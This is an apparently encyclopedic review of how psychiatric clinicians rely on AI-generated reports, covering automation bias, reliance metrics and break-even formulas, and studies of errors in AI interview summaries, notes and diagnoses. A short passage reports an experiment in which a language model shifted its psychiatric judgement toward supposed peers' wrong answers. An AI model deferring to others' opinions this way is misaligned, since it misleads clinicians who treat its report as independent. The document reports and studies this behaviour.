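# Clinician reliance on AI-generated reports in psychiatric diagnosis and treatment

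## AI reports in psychiatry and how reliance on them is measured

Psychiatric clinicians increasingly read AI reports before they decide on a diagnosis or treatment. An AI report is any machine-generated text, score or recommendation about a patient that a clinician reads before or while deciding. Many now come from large language models, which learn from text and can summarise, answer questions and write reports. Others come from older forms of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Van Zyl (2026) reports in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that psychologists already use AI for tasks ranging from note-taking and report writing to diagnosis and treatment planning.

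According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), AI-generated reports shift the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer. The clinician accepts, rejects or revises a draft instead of starting from scratch. Whether patients benefit depends on how well clinicians review these drafts. Researchers who study reliance try to measure this by checking whether clinicians follow the AI when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong.

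### Five kinds of report

One invented patient illustrates all five. A 34-year-old man tells a psychiatrist that he has felt low for six weeks and wakes at four every morning. He also mentions in passing that for two weeks last spring he hardly slept, felt wonderful and spent his savings.

An interview summary condenses the conversation into a paragraph, which might report six weeks of low mood, early waking and no current suicidal thoughts. A drafted clinical note puts the same material under the medical record's headings, adds a description of the patient's mental state and a plan, and is ready for the clinician to sign. A suggested diagnosis might be a ranked list with a depressive episode first and bipolar disorder second. A treatment recommendation names a drug and a dose, such as 50 mg a day of sertraline, a common antidepressant. A risk score is a number that software computes from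 the patient's health records, such as a 2% chance of a suicide attempt within 90 days, sometimes with an alert when the number passes a threshold.

Reliance is easiest to study when a report suggests a diagnosis or drug, because researchers can check whether the clinician's choice matches it. A summary recommends nothing, so it influences clinicians through what it includes and omits. Risk scores pose a different problem, because whether one patient with a 2% risk attempts suicide does not show whether the 2% was right. A score's accuracy can only be judged from the outcomes of many patients.

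### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it oneself, even when other information contradicts it. The concept is older than language models. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) trace it to research in aviation and healthcare, which have long relied on automated tools. They quote the definition of Mosier and colleagues: "the tendency to use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking".

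Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem or act on it because the machine gave no prompt, as when a flight crew overlooks a fault because no warning light came on. A commission error is following wrong advice from the machine, as when the crew shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm.

Both omission and commission errors can occur in the case of the 34-year-old man. If the interview summary leaves out his spending spree and the psychiatrist, working from it an hour later, never asks about mania, she makes an omission error. If she remembers the spree but still accepts "depressive episode" and prescribes sertraline alone, she makes a commission error. This error is serious because an antidepressant without a mood stabiliser can trigger mania in a person with bipolar disorder. Van Zyl likewise emphasises that the clinician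 follows the incorrect advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it.

AHRQ ties automation bias to time pressure and heavy workload, and separates it from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially a highly reliable one. Complacency grows as the system builds a good record. An experiment with twenty cases in an afternoon may therefore be enough to show automation bias, but it is unlikely to reproduce the complacency of a clinician whose software has been right for a year.

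### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the first judgement

Automation bias describes a mental process, while the following terms describe outcomes that can be measured. Over-reliance means following AI output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An override is any decision, good or bad, that departs from what the AI report recommends.

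Counting how often clinicians agree with the AI is an obvious but poor way to measure reliance. A psychiatrist who reads "depressive episode" in a report and records that diagnosis may have followed the suggestion, or may have reached the diagnosis before opening the file. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement rates mix these two cases together. Agreement without reliance can be common. Suppose a clinician choosing between two diagnoses is right in 66% of cases, an AI is right in 70%, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 0.66 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.30, or about 56%, of cases even if the clinician never sees the AI's answer.

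In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians to sort hoarse patients and healthy controls into seven categories using voice recordings and background information. One to two weeks later, the clinicians saw the same cases again, along with their first answers and a card showing the AI's category and reasoning. In 371 of the 800 assessments, the clinicians had chosen the same category as the AI before they saw the card.

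In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the level of reliance as the probability that a decision-maker ends up with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. Reliance is undefined when the two agree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses an older measure based on the same idea, the switch fraction, which is the number of switches to the AI's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements.

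All this requires an unaided first judgement. With it, and with a correct answer to score against, a case in which exactly one of the two was right at the start can end in four ways. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, take the scheme from Schemmer and colleagues:

| Clinician at first | AI | What the clinician does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance |
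| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes the answer | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows that end with a correct answer, and relative self-reliance is the same share for the last two rows. A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both. The laryngology clinicians had a relative AI reliance of 0.39 (94 of 240) and a relative self-reliance of 0.73 (74 of 102). They failed to adopt a correct AI answer 146 times and gave up a correct answer of their own 28 times, so they both under-relied and over-relied on the AI, but under-reliance was much more common.

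The drawback of asking for a first judgement is that it makes clinicians think before they see the AI report, which they may not do on a busy ward, and gives them an answer to defend. Hou and colleagues concede that their design cannot fully separate the effect of the card from the effect of a second look. They report, however, that clinicians changed a correct first answer in only 5.1% of cases when the AI agreed with it, but swapped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 23.5%. A second look alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The other common design compares clinicians who see the AI report with a separate group who do not, which leaves the workflow intact but shows only group averages.

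Research on how to measure reliance comes mostly from outside medicine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective outcomes. Twenty collected a first judgement, and 20 used laypeople or crowd workers. About half scored over-reliance more crudely than the table does, using only whether the AI and the final answer were right. That scoring counts people as over-reliant if they were wrong at first, saw wrong advice and stayed wrong, even though the advice may have had no effect.

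Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that the usual definition judges reliance by hindsight. A clinician who knows that the AI is right in 80% of cases like this one, and whose own guess is little better than a coin toss, does well to follow it. One time in five she will be wrong, and a researcher will record over-reliance. The usual definition can also conflict with overall accuracy. When clinicians with AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet case-by-case scoring may attribute most of the loss to wrong advice they accepted. The laryngology data partly fit this pattern. Accepting every card would have given 67% accuracy, while the clinicians finished at 56.8%, yet their accuracy still fell in the cases where the AI was wrong.

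Guo and colleagues split the loss into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other, discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Discrimination was weak among Hou and colleagues' clinicians. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its category in 39% of cases where it was right and 30% where it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling such clinicians to change how much they trust the AI would move both percentages in the same direction without helping them tell good advice from bad.

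### Why some of the advice has to be wrong

If the AI is right in every case of an experiment, a clinician who copies its answers without reading the reports gets the same 100% score as one who checks every line and agrees. Such a study therefore cannot detect over-reliance.

Even when a study includes cases where the AI is wrong, the overall rate at which people follow it doesn't show whether they follow it in the right cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7%. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject the AI's output only when it is wrong and correct every error, but 33.3% if they reject it only when it is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers evaluate responses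 to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

Studies of reliance also need enough incorrect outputs to estimate their effect precisely. Hou and colleagues had 264 assessments with a wrong card, yet the 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy on them, 8.7 percentage points, ran from 1.2 to 18.6. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would have had only about 40 such assessments. Experimenters therefore often plant errors, as in the radiology and chatbot trials. Real AI reports also contain errors, so planting them is not unrealistic in itself, but experimenters choose how often the planted errors occur, and that rate need not match any product's.

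### Assisted accuracy and the break-even point

A short formula makes it possible to carry results from a study with many planted errors over to an AI with few. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. Let *a* be the clinician's accuracy, with the AI report in hand, in cases where the AI is right, and *b* the clinician's accuracy in cases where it is wrong. Assisted accuracy *T* is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs:

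T = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Now let *u* be the clinician's accuracy without any AI, and assume that *u* is the same in the cases the AI gets right and in those it gets wrong. The AI report helps when T is greater than u:

p·a + (1 − p)·b > u

p·(a − b) > u − b

Provided *a* is larger than *b*, dividing by (a − b) gives the break-even accuracy, the level the AI must exceed before the clinician does better with it than without it:

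p* = (u − b) / (a − b)

In a hypothetical example, clinicians' unaided accuracy is 0.66, rising to 0.85 when the AI is right and falling to 0.40 when it is wrong. The break-even AI accuracy, p*, is then 0.26 / 0.45, or about 0.58. With an AI that is right in 80% of cases, assisted accuracy is 0.76, a gain of ten points. With one that is right in 50%, it is 0.625, which is lower than unaided accuracy. The break-even point is above one half because a wrong report lowers accuracy by more (26 points) than a right one raises it (19). If clinicians resisted wrong advice less well, so that *b* fell to 0.20, the AI would have to be right in about 71% of cases. If wrong advice did not lower their accuracy, any AI that was sometimes right would help.

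The assumption about *u* rarely holds in practice, since cases that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for people as well. In the laryngology study, unaided accuracy was 55.2% where the AI was right and 38.6% where it was wrong. With separate values for the two groups, u₁ where the AI is right and u₀ where it is wrong, the break-even point becomes

p* = (u₀ − b) / [(a − u₁) + (u₀ − b)]

In the study by Hou and colleagues, clinicians scored 70.0% when the card was right and 29.9% when it was wrong. The simple formula, which uses their overall unaided accuracy of 49.8%, gives a break-even AI accuracy of about 50%. The fuller formula gives about 37%, because clinicians already answered many of the wrong-card cases incorrectly without help. The study's AI was right in 67% of assessments, so both formulas predict a gain from using it. For a weaker system that is right in 45% of cases, the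 simple formula predicts a loss and the fuller one a small gain.

Applying *a* and *b* from one AI to another has two further limitations. Clinicians may behave differently with a better AI. If its good record makes them complacent, *b* will drop as *p* rises, and the forecast will be too optimistic. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so the formula gives a missed bipolar disorder the same weight as a needless referral, regardless of how much each harms the patient.

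### When the right answer is itself uncertain

Every measure described so far depends on knowing which cases the AI got wrong. Researchers identify these cases using a reference standard, the judgement a study counts as correct. In the laryngology study, tissue examination confirmed the cancers and precancerous lesions. Psychiatry has no laboratory test to confirm most diagnoses, so the reference standard is usually expert consensus.

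*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) describes the more careful ways to reach a best-estimate diagnosis, in which experts review interviews, records and relatives' accounts, sometimes over months, before they agree. In one example, five child psychiatrists followed patients for at least three months and had access to everything except the result of the interview schedule they were evaluating. Panels in studies of AI reports likewise need to work without seeing the AI's answer, since it may influence their diagnosis. Readers often cannot tell how careful a panel was. When Eijsbroek and colleagues applied their 20 reporting standards to 30 published studies, the studies omitted a third of the standards on average.

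Most reliance experiments use a simpler method, the vignette, which is a written case that stands in for a patient and has a diagnosis its writers have agreed on. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) tested how far other doctors would agree with such diagnoses. They recruited 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries, 15 in Europe and four in South America. Each doctor read up to two vignettes, drawn at random from nine, and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. For the analysis, the researchers merged closely related diagnoses, such as the subtypes of schizophrenia.

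Agreement was modest: two doctors who read the same vignette gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.48. By Krippendorff's convention, values below 0.67 are poor. Agreement was not significantly higher among psychiatrists than among trainees, or among doctors with 15 years' experience than among beginners.

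The doctors' diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis in 66% of assessments, the figure used for unaided accuracy in the invented example. Accuracy varied widely between vignettes. For the bipolar vignette, 94% of doctors gave the reference diagnosis, but for one of the schizophrenia vignettes 37% did, and the most common answer was obsessive-compulsive disorder, at 41%. In another schizophrenia vignette, 45% chose personality disorder and 43% chose schizophrenia.

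The doctors volunteered, and written cases don't show the patient's manner or let the doctor ask questions. Boberg and colleagues nonetheless think their figure may be close to an upper bound, because every doctor had identical information and a short list to choose from. Live interviews have not reliably produced better agreement. They cite the field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, in which agreement on a comparable scale was 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for depression. *Clinical Activity and Psychopathological Knowledge Are Related to Real-World Performance* refers to a benchmark in which 30 internationally known experts on the schizophrenia spectrum each diagnosed two typical vignettes, and only a third got both right.

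This affects what counts as a wrong diagnosis in a study of reliance. If an AI report had suggested obsessive-compulsive disorder for the schizophrenia vignette, a doctor who accepted it would count as over-reliant, even though more of her colleagues chose that diagnosis than chose schizophrenia. The scoring is defensible because ICD-10 ranks psychotic disorders above obsessive-compulsive disorder when symptoms of both are present. Boberg and colleagues also suspect that many doctors focused on the conspicuous obsessions and gave the psychotic symptoms too little weight. But the researchers call their reference diagnoses points of comparison "rather than a definitive ground truth", and no further test could settle which diagnosis is correct.

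Errors by the expert panel can have a large effect on measured over-reliance. If an AI choosing between two diagnoses is right in 80% of cases, and the panel is wrong in 10%, independently of the AI, the study will label the AI wrong in 26% of cases. These include 18% in which only the AI is wrong and 8% in which only the panel is. Nearly a third of the supposed over-reliance would then consist of doctors accepting a correct answer. This share rises with the AI's accuracy, reaching about two thirds when the AI is right in 95% of cases.

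Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing cases on which experts nearly always agree, like the bipolar vignette, though the results then show only how clinicians handle easy cases. They can also insert indisputable errors, such as recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic. Or they can measure only the advice's influence, by giving randomly assigned groups different advice on the same vignette and comparing their answers. That design needs no reference standard, but it can't show whether clinicians were right to change their answers.

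## What AI-written psychiatric reports contain and get wrong

To produce a report, AI software questions the patient or records someone else doing so, turns the answers into text, condenses the text and often infers a diagnosis. An error at any step can reach the clinician. A system from KAIST, a South Korean university, shows how the steps fit together because its designers published its questioning rules along with its results.

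### From the patient's answers to the clinician's screen

*Toward Flexible Psychiatric History-Taking and Visualization* (Jung, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI interviewer for a patient's first psychiatric appointment. The researchers first spoke to six clinicians, who often have about 30 minutes for this interview and run out of time. In South Korean hospitals, a trainee typically takes the history before the psychiatrist sees the patient, and the clinicians thought software could do some of this work.

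The patient types answers into a chat window. The first question is "What brings you here today?" After each answer, the software checks whether the reply was relevant, clear, informative and detailed enough, and if it wasn't, asks up to two follow-up questions. It then stops if time is up or if it has enough information to account for a likely disorder. Otherwise, it plans the next question.

The software plans its questions using a knowledge base drawn from DSM-5. The knowledge base links symptoms to the disorders they may indicate, and also covers six areas of daily functioning, such as self-care and getting along with other people. In the published example, a patient feels down, enjoys nothing and can't concentrate on his studies, so the software infers depression. When he says he also sleeps badly, it adds anxiety as a possibility. It then compares the symptoms of both disorders with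 what he has said, finds that he hasn't mentioned excessive worry, and asks about that next. The main tests covered five conditions: depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and insomnia.

An early hypothesis therefore affects which questions the patient is asked. The 34-year-old man's low mood and early waking would probably lead the software to ask about other signs of depression, such as changes in appetite and energy. It might never ask about mania unless he brought up last spring himself or bipolar disorder became one of the software's hypotheses. If mania never came up, even an accurate summary of the interview would leave out what happened last spring, the most important fact about him.

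When the interview ends, the clinician opens a dashboard with the full conversation on the left and a summary on the right. The summary lists the patient's main complaint, symptoms, problems in daily life and possible disorders, along with topics the software didn't have time to cover. Clicking an item highlights the patient's words it came from.

Jung and colleagues tested the system on simulated patients to avoid asking vulnerable people inappropriate questions. GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI language model that ran the interviewer, also played the 1,440 patients. There were 30 for each combination of eight diagnostic profiles (the five disorders and three pairs of them) and six ways of talking, such as reserved, verbose or upset. The main measure was completeness, the share of essential items the software had collected by a given time. With patients who spoke plainly, completeness passed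 0.90 within ten minutes for depression, anxiety and insomnia. After 30 minutes it had reached only 0.83 for ADHD, and 0.78 for ADHD combined with depression. Some simulated ADHD patients talked about guilt over missed deadlines and feeling lonely and anxious, and the software responded by asking about depression and anxiety.

Completeness measures how much information the software collected, not whether the dashboard reported it correctly. Jung and colleagues also expect real patients to be less predictable than simulated ones, and consider the scores a likely upper bound.

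Nineteen clinicians then reviewed five conversations each, along with the dashboards. They rated the information gathered 3.69 out of 5 on average. Scores of 3 and 4 both mean there was enough for a first impression, but a 3 means there was no attempt to rule out other disorders, and a 4 means there was too little information to rule them out. One psychiatrist compared the interviewer to a first-year trainee. Ten clinicians valued its broad coverage, and nine wanted it to explore the patient's story in more depth.

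### Checking drafted notes against the recording

Measuring a summary's accuracy requires comparing it with the interview. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for six admission interviews at the Charité hospital in Berlin, with nurses, doctors and lay volunteers playing the patients. A smartphone app called QUIXXS recorded each conversation and transcribed it with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, summarized the transcript in segments of about five minutes. The app then combined these summaries and used them to fill in a template. The interviewer wrote a separate report under the same headings. One of the study's authors works for the company that develops the app.

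The researchers checked both reports against the audio, using 209 yes-or-no items such as whether the patient drinks alcohol or has visual hallucinations. The human reports were right on 94% of items and the AI reports on 78%. The gap was widest for the patient's complaints and the diagnosis:

| Part of the report | Human accuracy | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical history | 0.98 | 0.92 |
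| Medication | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Psychiatric history | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Psychopathology (signs and symptoms) | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Current complaints | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Preliminary diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The overall accuracy of 78% overstates how well the AI reports did, because most of the 209 items did not apply to any given patient, and a report that omitted them was scored as correct. On average, an AI report missed 33.5 items that were in the recording, against 6.3 for a human report. Together with the published accuracy scores, these counts imply that each interview contained about 60 relevant items, so a blank report would have scored about 70%. The AI reports captured slightly under half of the relevant items and the human reports about nine in ten.

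The AI reports also contained more unsupported statements, an average of 13.2 against 7.0, but with only six interviews the difference could be due to chance. Some errors began in the transcript. One patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards, a test of concentration, but the transcript had only three of the five letters right, which made his concentration look impaired. Elsewhere, "hypertonia", meaning high blood pressure, became "hypothermia".

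Other errors arose after the transcription. A patient had switched from one antidepressant, sertraline, to another, mirtazapine, and mentioned that he now slept better. The AI report stated that he took mirtazapine "against sleep problems", mistaking a side effect for the reason for the prescription. A psychiatrist reading this might misjudge how his depression had responded to medication. The report also left out that he had never had psychotherapy or been an inpatient, which a psychiatrist would need to know when choosing his next treatment.

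Reports with errors like these can still read well. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) asked 249 licensed psychologists to rate reports on four invented child cases without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. Readability ratings were almost identical, according to *Are AI Psychological and Psychiatric Reports Accurate?* by NovoPsych, which sells AI report-writing software. The psychologists rated 65% of the human summaries average or better, compared with 52% of the AI summaries. For recommendations, the figures were 55% for the humans and 73% for the AI.

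Overall, 49% preferred the human report, 36% the AI report and 15% neither. Asked whether they would be comfortable signing the report, 49.6% said yes for the human version and 43.1% for the AI version. GPT-4 took about a minute and a half per report, while the human writers took two and a half hours. The study used the model as it was in November 2023, and no clinician corrected its drafts. The ratings covered writing, organisation, summaries and recommendations, so they do not show whether each statement matched the case material. Researchers have separately planted errors in summaries to test whether clinicians rate those summaries lower.

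### Symptoms in a transcript and symptoms on video

Newer models have narrowed the gap with clinicians in assessing psychopathology, at least when they receive a clean transcript. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), from the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim, compared ten language models with 108 clinicians, 71% of them doctors training in psychiatry. In three interviews, the same trained performer improvised a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. Clinicians and models rated 100 symptoms from the AMDP system, a catalogue widely used in German-speaking psychiatry, as absent, present or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings. The clinicians watched the interviews on video, while the models received transcripts that a researcher had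 corrected by hand.

The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each matched the panel's reference on 72% of items, while clinicians matched it on 68% on average. Individual clinicians ranged from 36% to 89%, and GPT-5.1 did better than about 64% of them. Its lead over the clinicians was not statistically significant in any of the three interviews after correction for multiple tests. Lenz and colleagues also note that choosing the best of ten models after seeing the results inflates that model's score; all ten averaged 61% in the same set-up. The clinicians' most common answer to each item matched the reference on 231 of 300 items (77%), a higher share than GPT-5.1's.

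GPT-5.1 and the clinicians tended to make different mistakes. When the clinicians' most common answer was wrong, they had usually rated a symptom as present or absent when the panel thought the interview gave too little information (44 of 69 errors). GPT-5.1 often marked a symptom "not assessable" when the panel considered it absent (28 of 84 errors). Some of this caution was reasonable, because nine of the 100 symptoms, including blunted emotional expression and motor restlessness, require observing the patient. GPT-5.1 marked these nine as not assessable in 17 of 27 ratings. In the schizophrenia interview, it got none of them right.

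A rating of "not assessable" is useful because it shows the clinician what to examine in person. But GPT-5.1 also gave definite ratings to 33 items that the panel considered unassessable, so a clinician can't assume from an "absent" rating in such a report that the interviewer looked for the symptom.

### Too many diagnoses

Inferring a disorder adds another source of error. Alba, a commercial AI interviewer, starts with open questions and forms a hypothesis, like the KAIST system. It then works through the DSM-5 criteria one at a time and estimates how likely the patient is to have each of nine disorders. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) tested Alba on 303 people recruited online. Of these, 248 said a clinician had diagnosed them with a mental health condition, and 55 were healthy controls. The researchers counted any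 estimate of 50% or more as a diagnosis and compared the results with those of standard questionnaires.

Alba detected 74% of the people who reported a diagnosis of depression. Its specificity, the share of people without a disorder whom it correctly cleared, was only 0.45 for depression and 0.39 for generalised anxiety. It diagnosed depression in about 60 of the 110 participants who had not reported it. The questionnaires' specificity was similarly low, at 0.43 and 0.47. For the other seven disorders, Alba's specificity was between 0.72 and 0.90. Some of the diagnoses counted as false positives may have been correct, because Alba's results were compared only with the past diagnoses that participants reported.

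The study's headline result should be treated with caution. *AI Interviews Outperform Standard Mental Health Rating Scales*, a Lund University text carried by Neuroscience News, reports that Alba was more accurate than the questionnaires for eight of nine disorders. It also identifies Sikström, who led the research, as the founder of the company behind Alba. In the paper's table, Alba agrees with the reported diagnoses better than the questionnaires do for six disorders, equally well for two and less well for one, generalised anxiety. The table measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance. The kappa for depression is 0.54 in the table, but the sensitivity and specificity published in the same paper imply a value of about 0.19. Either one set of figures is wrong or the researchers calculated them in a way the paper does not explain.

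Overdiagnosis also occurs when a model reads a written case instead of interviewing a patient. *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning and diagnosis* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues) used 93 vignettes from a DSM-5 casebook. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when simply asked for the most likely diagnoses, named the casebook's diagnosis about 77% of the time, but only about 40% of the diagnoses it suggested were correct.

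The researchers then took the decision trees from a handbook of differential diagnosis and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time. The model answered the questions, and its answers determined the path to a diagnosis. The share of its suggestions that were correct rose to about 65%, but the share of casebook diagnoses it found fell to about 71%. A clinician reading the report would therefore see roughly one wrong suggestion for every two right ones. Sarma told Dolan that he expected much worse performance in real practice, because a vignette already contains the relevant facts.

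The Berlin app erred in the other direction, often giving no diagnosis. These systems used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the task each was given probably matters too. A request for likely diagnoses encourages a long list, while a template allows fields to be left blank. Lenz and colleagues offered "not assessable" as an answer, and GPT-5.1 used it more often than the clinicians did. A clinician who doesn't know the software's instructions will find it hard to tell whether a long list of diagnoses reflects the patient's condition or those instructions.

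### When the report repeats an opinion

Lenz and colleagues simulated using GPT-5.1 as a second opinion for 2,091 pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. The model rated the transcripts without seeing any clinician's ratings, and a second opinion is most valuable when it is independent of the first. When clinicians disagreed in the depression interview, picking one of their two answers at random was right 42% of the time, while taking GPT-5.1's answer was right 69% of the time. In the schizophrenia interview, the gain was smaller, from 41% to 52%, and a board-certified colleague's rating did better, at 59%.

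In ordinary use, a model's input may well include someone's opinion before the model gives its own assessment. *A controlled trial examining large language model conformity in psychiatric assessment using the Asch paradigm* (Shoval et al., 2025) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answers. Shoval and colleagues showed a language model the answers of supposed peers before asking for its own, and its psychiatric judgement shifted towards the wrong answers. The experiment used a single model and simplified tasks, so it can't show how often this happens in clinics.

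An opinion can reach a model in many ways. A referral letter may contain the phrase "recurrent depression", or the psychiatrist may think aloud while the app is recording. Patients may also name their own diagnosis, and Sikström and colleagues could not rule out that a few of their participants had done so with Alba.

An AI report that agrees with a psychiatrist's diagnosis is hard to interpret unless she knows what the model was given. Suppose she is choosing between two diagnoses and is right in 66% of cases, the AI is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right in 0.66 × 0.80 / (0.66 × 0.80 + 0.34 × 0.20), or about 89%, of cases. If the AI has instead seen her diagnosis and always repeats it, they agree every time and are right in 66% of cases. She would feel more confident in both situations, but she would have reason to only in the first.

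### What a reader can catch without the interview

Psychiatrists can catch some errors just by reading the report. The Berlin transcripts contained "Zuprexa" for the antipsychotic Zyprexa, a misspelling a psychiatrist would spot if it reached the report. Some AI reports had content under the wrong heading, which is also easy to notice. A careful reader can compare each suggested diagnosis with the symptoms listed above it and strike out any diagnosis whose criteria aren't met. She can also question statements that the software had no means of checking. For example, QUIXXS worked from words alone, yet its reports described disturbances of movement, often wrongly.

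A plausible but false statement is harder to catch. The phrase "mirtazapine against sleep problems" looks normal, and a reader can only spot the mistake by checking what the patient said about his earlier treatment. Links like those in the KAIST dashboard make this check quick, but they help less with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no item to click on. A reader can notice an empty heading, but a paragraph on psychiatric history can look complete without mentioning that the patient has never had psychotherapy.

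If the transcript is wrong, the reader needs the recording. One Berlin patient said her relationship had ended five to six months earlier, around the time her depression began. The transcript had "years" instead of "months", and the AI report repeated the error, so neither showed that the two events happened at about the same time. The clinician's memory can't always replace the recording. In another interview, the human report stated that the patient had recalled all three words in a memory test, while the AI report correctly recorded that he had not.

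Even a perfect recording contains only answers to the questions someone asked. If nobody asked the 34-year-old man about mania, the psychiatrist will have to ask him herself.

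## How AI reports and notes change clinicians' decisions

Whether an error in an AI report reaches the patient depends on how the clinician uses the report. Researchers in psychiatry have looked for effects on clinicians' recommendations in surveys, their ratings of their own work, and their entries in patients' records. These measures can disagree because a clinician may like a report but not follow it, or may follow it without realizing.

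### Clear signals and vague ones

*The Clinician in the Loop*, a 2025 preprint, surveyed 33 mental health professionals on how AI-generated multimodal data affected their decisions. Multimodal data combine several kinds of measurement, which in psychiatry might include a patient's voice, facial expression, movement and sleep. The professionals changed their recommendations when the data clearly indicated a different diagnosis, but nonspecific data had little effect.

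This response is sensible if the data are right. Suppose the 34-year-old man had worn a fitness tracker last spring, and it showed two weeks of three-hour nights and almost constant activity. A psychiatrist about to prescribe sertraline alone would have good reason to ask about mania first. Evidence that he has slept badly for the past six weeks should influence her much less, because poor sleep fits depression, bipolar disorder and many other conditions. But if the tracker had malfunctioned last spring, responding just as strongly to its readings could lead her to the wrong diagnosis.

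The preprint also reports that the data's low explainability led to clinical errors. Explainability is how well a user can understand why software produced a particular output. A clinician who can't follow the software's reasoning might accept a wrong conclusion she can't check, or reject a right one she sees no grounds for. The abstract doesn't distinguish between these mistakes or give an error rate. The difference affects the remedy, because a persuasive explanation would help a clinician who rejects correct output but could make another more likely to accept wrong output. Showing that low explainability caused the errors also requires comparing clinicians' errors on the same data with and without an explanation, and 33 respondents are few for that.

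### When a report arrives before the patient

NHS Talking Therapies, a public service in England, treats adults with common problems such as anxiety and depression. Psychological wellbeing practitioners, most of them early in their careers, do many of the first assessments. Some patients refer themselves through Limbic Access, a commercial chatbot that asks about their symptoms and sends a report to their health record before the appointment.

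The report gives the patient's risk level, then the main and secondary problems the software has inferred. It also lists what the patient hopes to get from treatment, which questionnaire scores exceed clinical thresholds, and what the patient considers the main problem. For patients who come through a family doctor or by telephone, the practitioner typically has only administrative details and a short free-text description.

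*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 131 practitioners in nine of these services. Each practitioner answered the same questions twice, first about recent assessments with a Limbic report and then about recent assessments without one. The researchers compared each practitioner's two sets of answers, so people who rate everything generously could not create a difference between them.

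| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | With the AI report | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Task performance | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Cognitive load (lower is better) | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The differences were 0.77 standard deviations for wellbeing, 0.42 for task performance and 0.48 for cognitive load, all statistically significant. "Task performance" means how easy practitioners found seven tasks, including assessing risk and identifying a diagnosis, not how well they did them. The largest differences were in preparing for the assessment and finishing it on time. Practitioners' ratings of how successful they had been did not differ significantly.

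A report can make an assessment feel easier whether or not it is correct. If it correctly names social anxiety as the main problem, the practitioner can spend the appointment exploring that. But the appointment may feel just as easy when the main problem is actually PTSD and the practitioner accepts the report without looking further. Mircea and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy, appointment length or patient outcomes, so we cannot tell from their results which happened more often.

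The two sets of assessments also involved different patients. Those who chose the chatbot may have been younger, more comfortable with technology or less unwell than those a doctor referred, and the researchers had no patient data to check this. They also could not separate the effect of the AI's inferences from that of the standard questionnaires in the same report, so an ordinary online form that collected those questionnaires might provide much of the benefit.

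The developer, Limbic Ltd, was closely involved in the study. It is listed among the authors' affiliations, and Eisen (2026), a clinical psychologist whose work at the company includes marketing, calls the study "Limbic's latest peer-reviewed paper" in *Sharing the load*. He concludes that "the jury is in: Limbic Access works".

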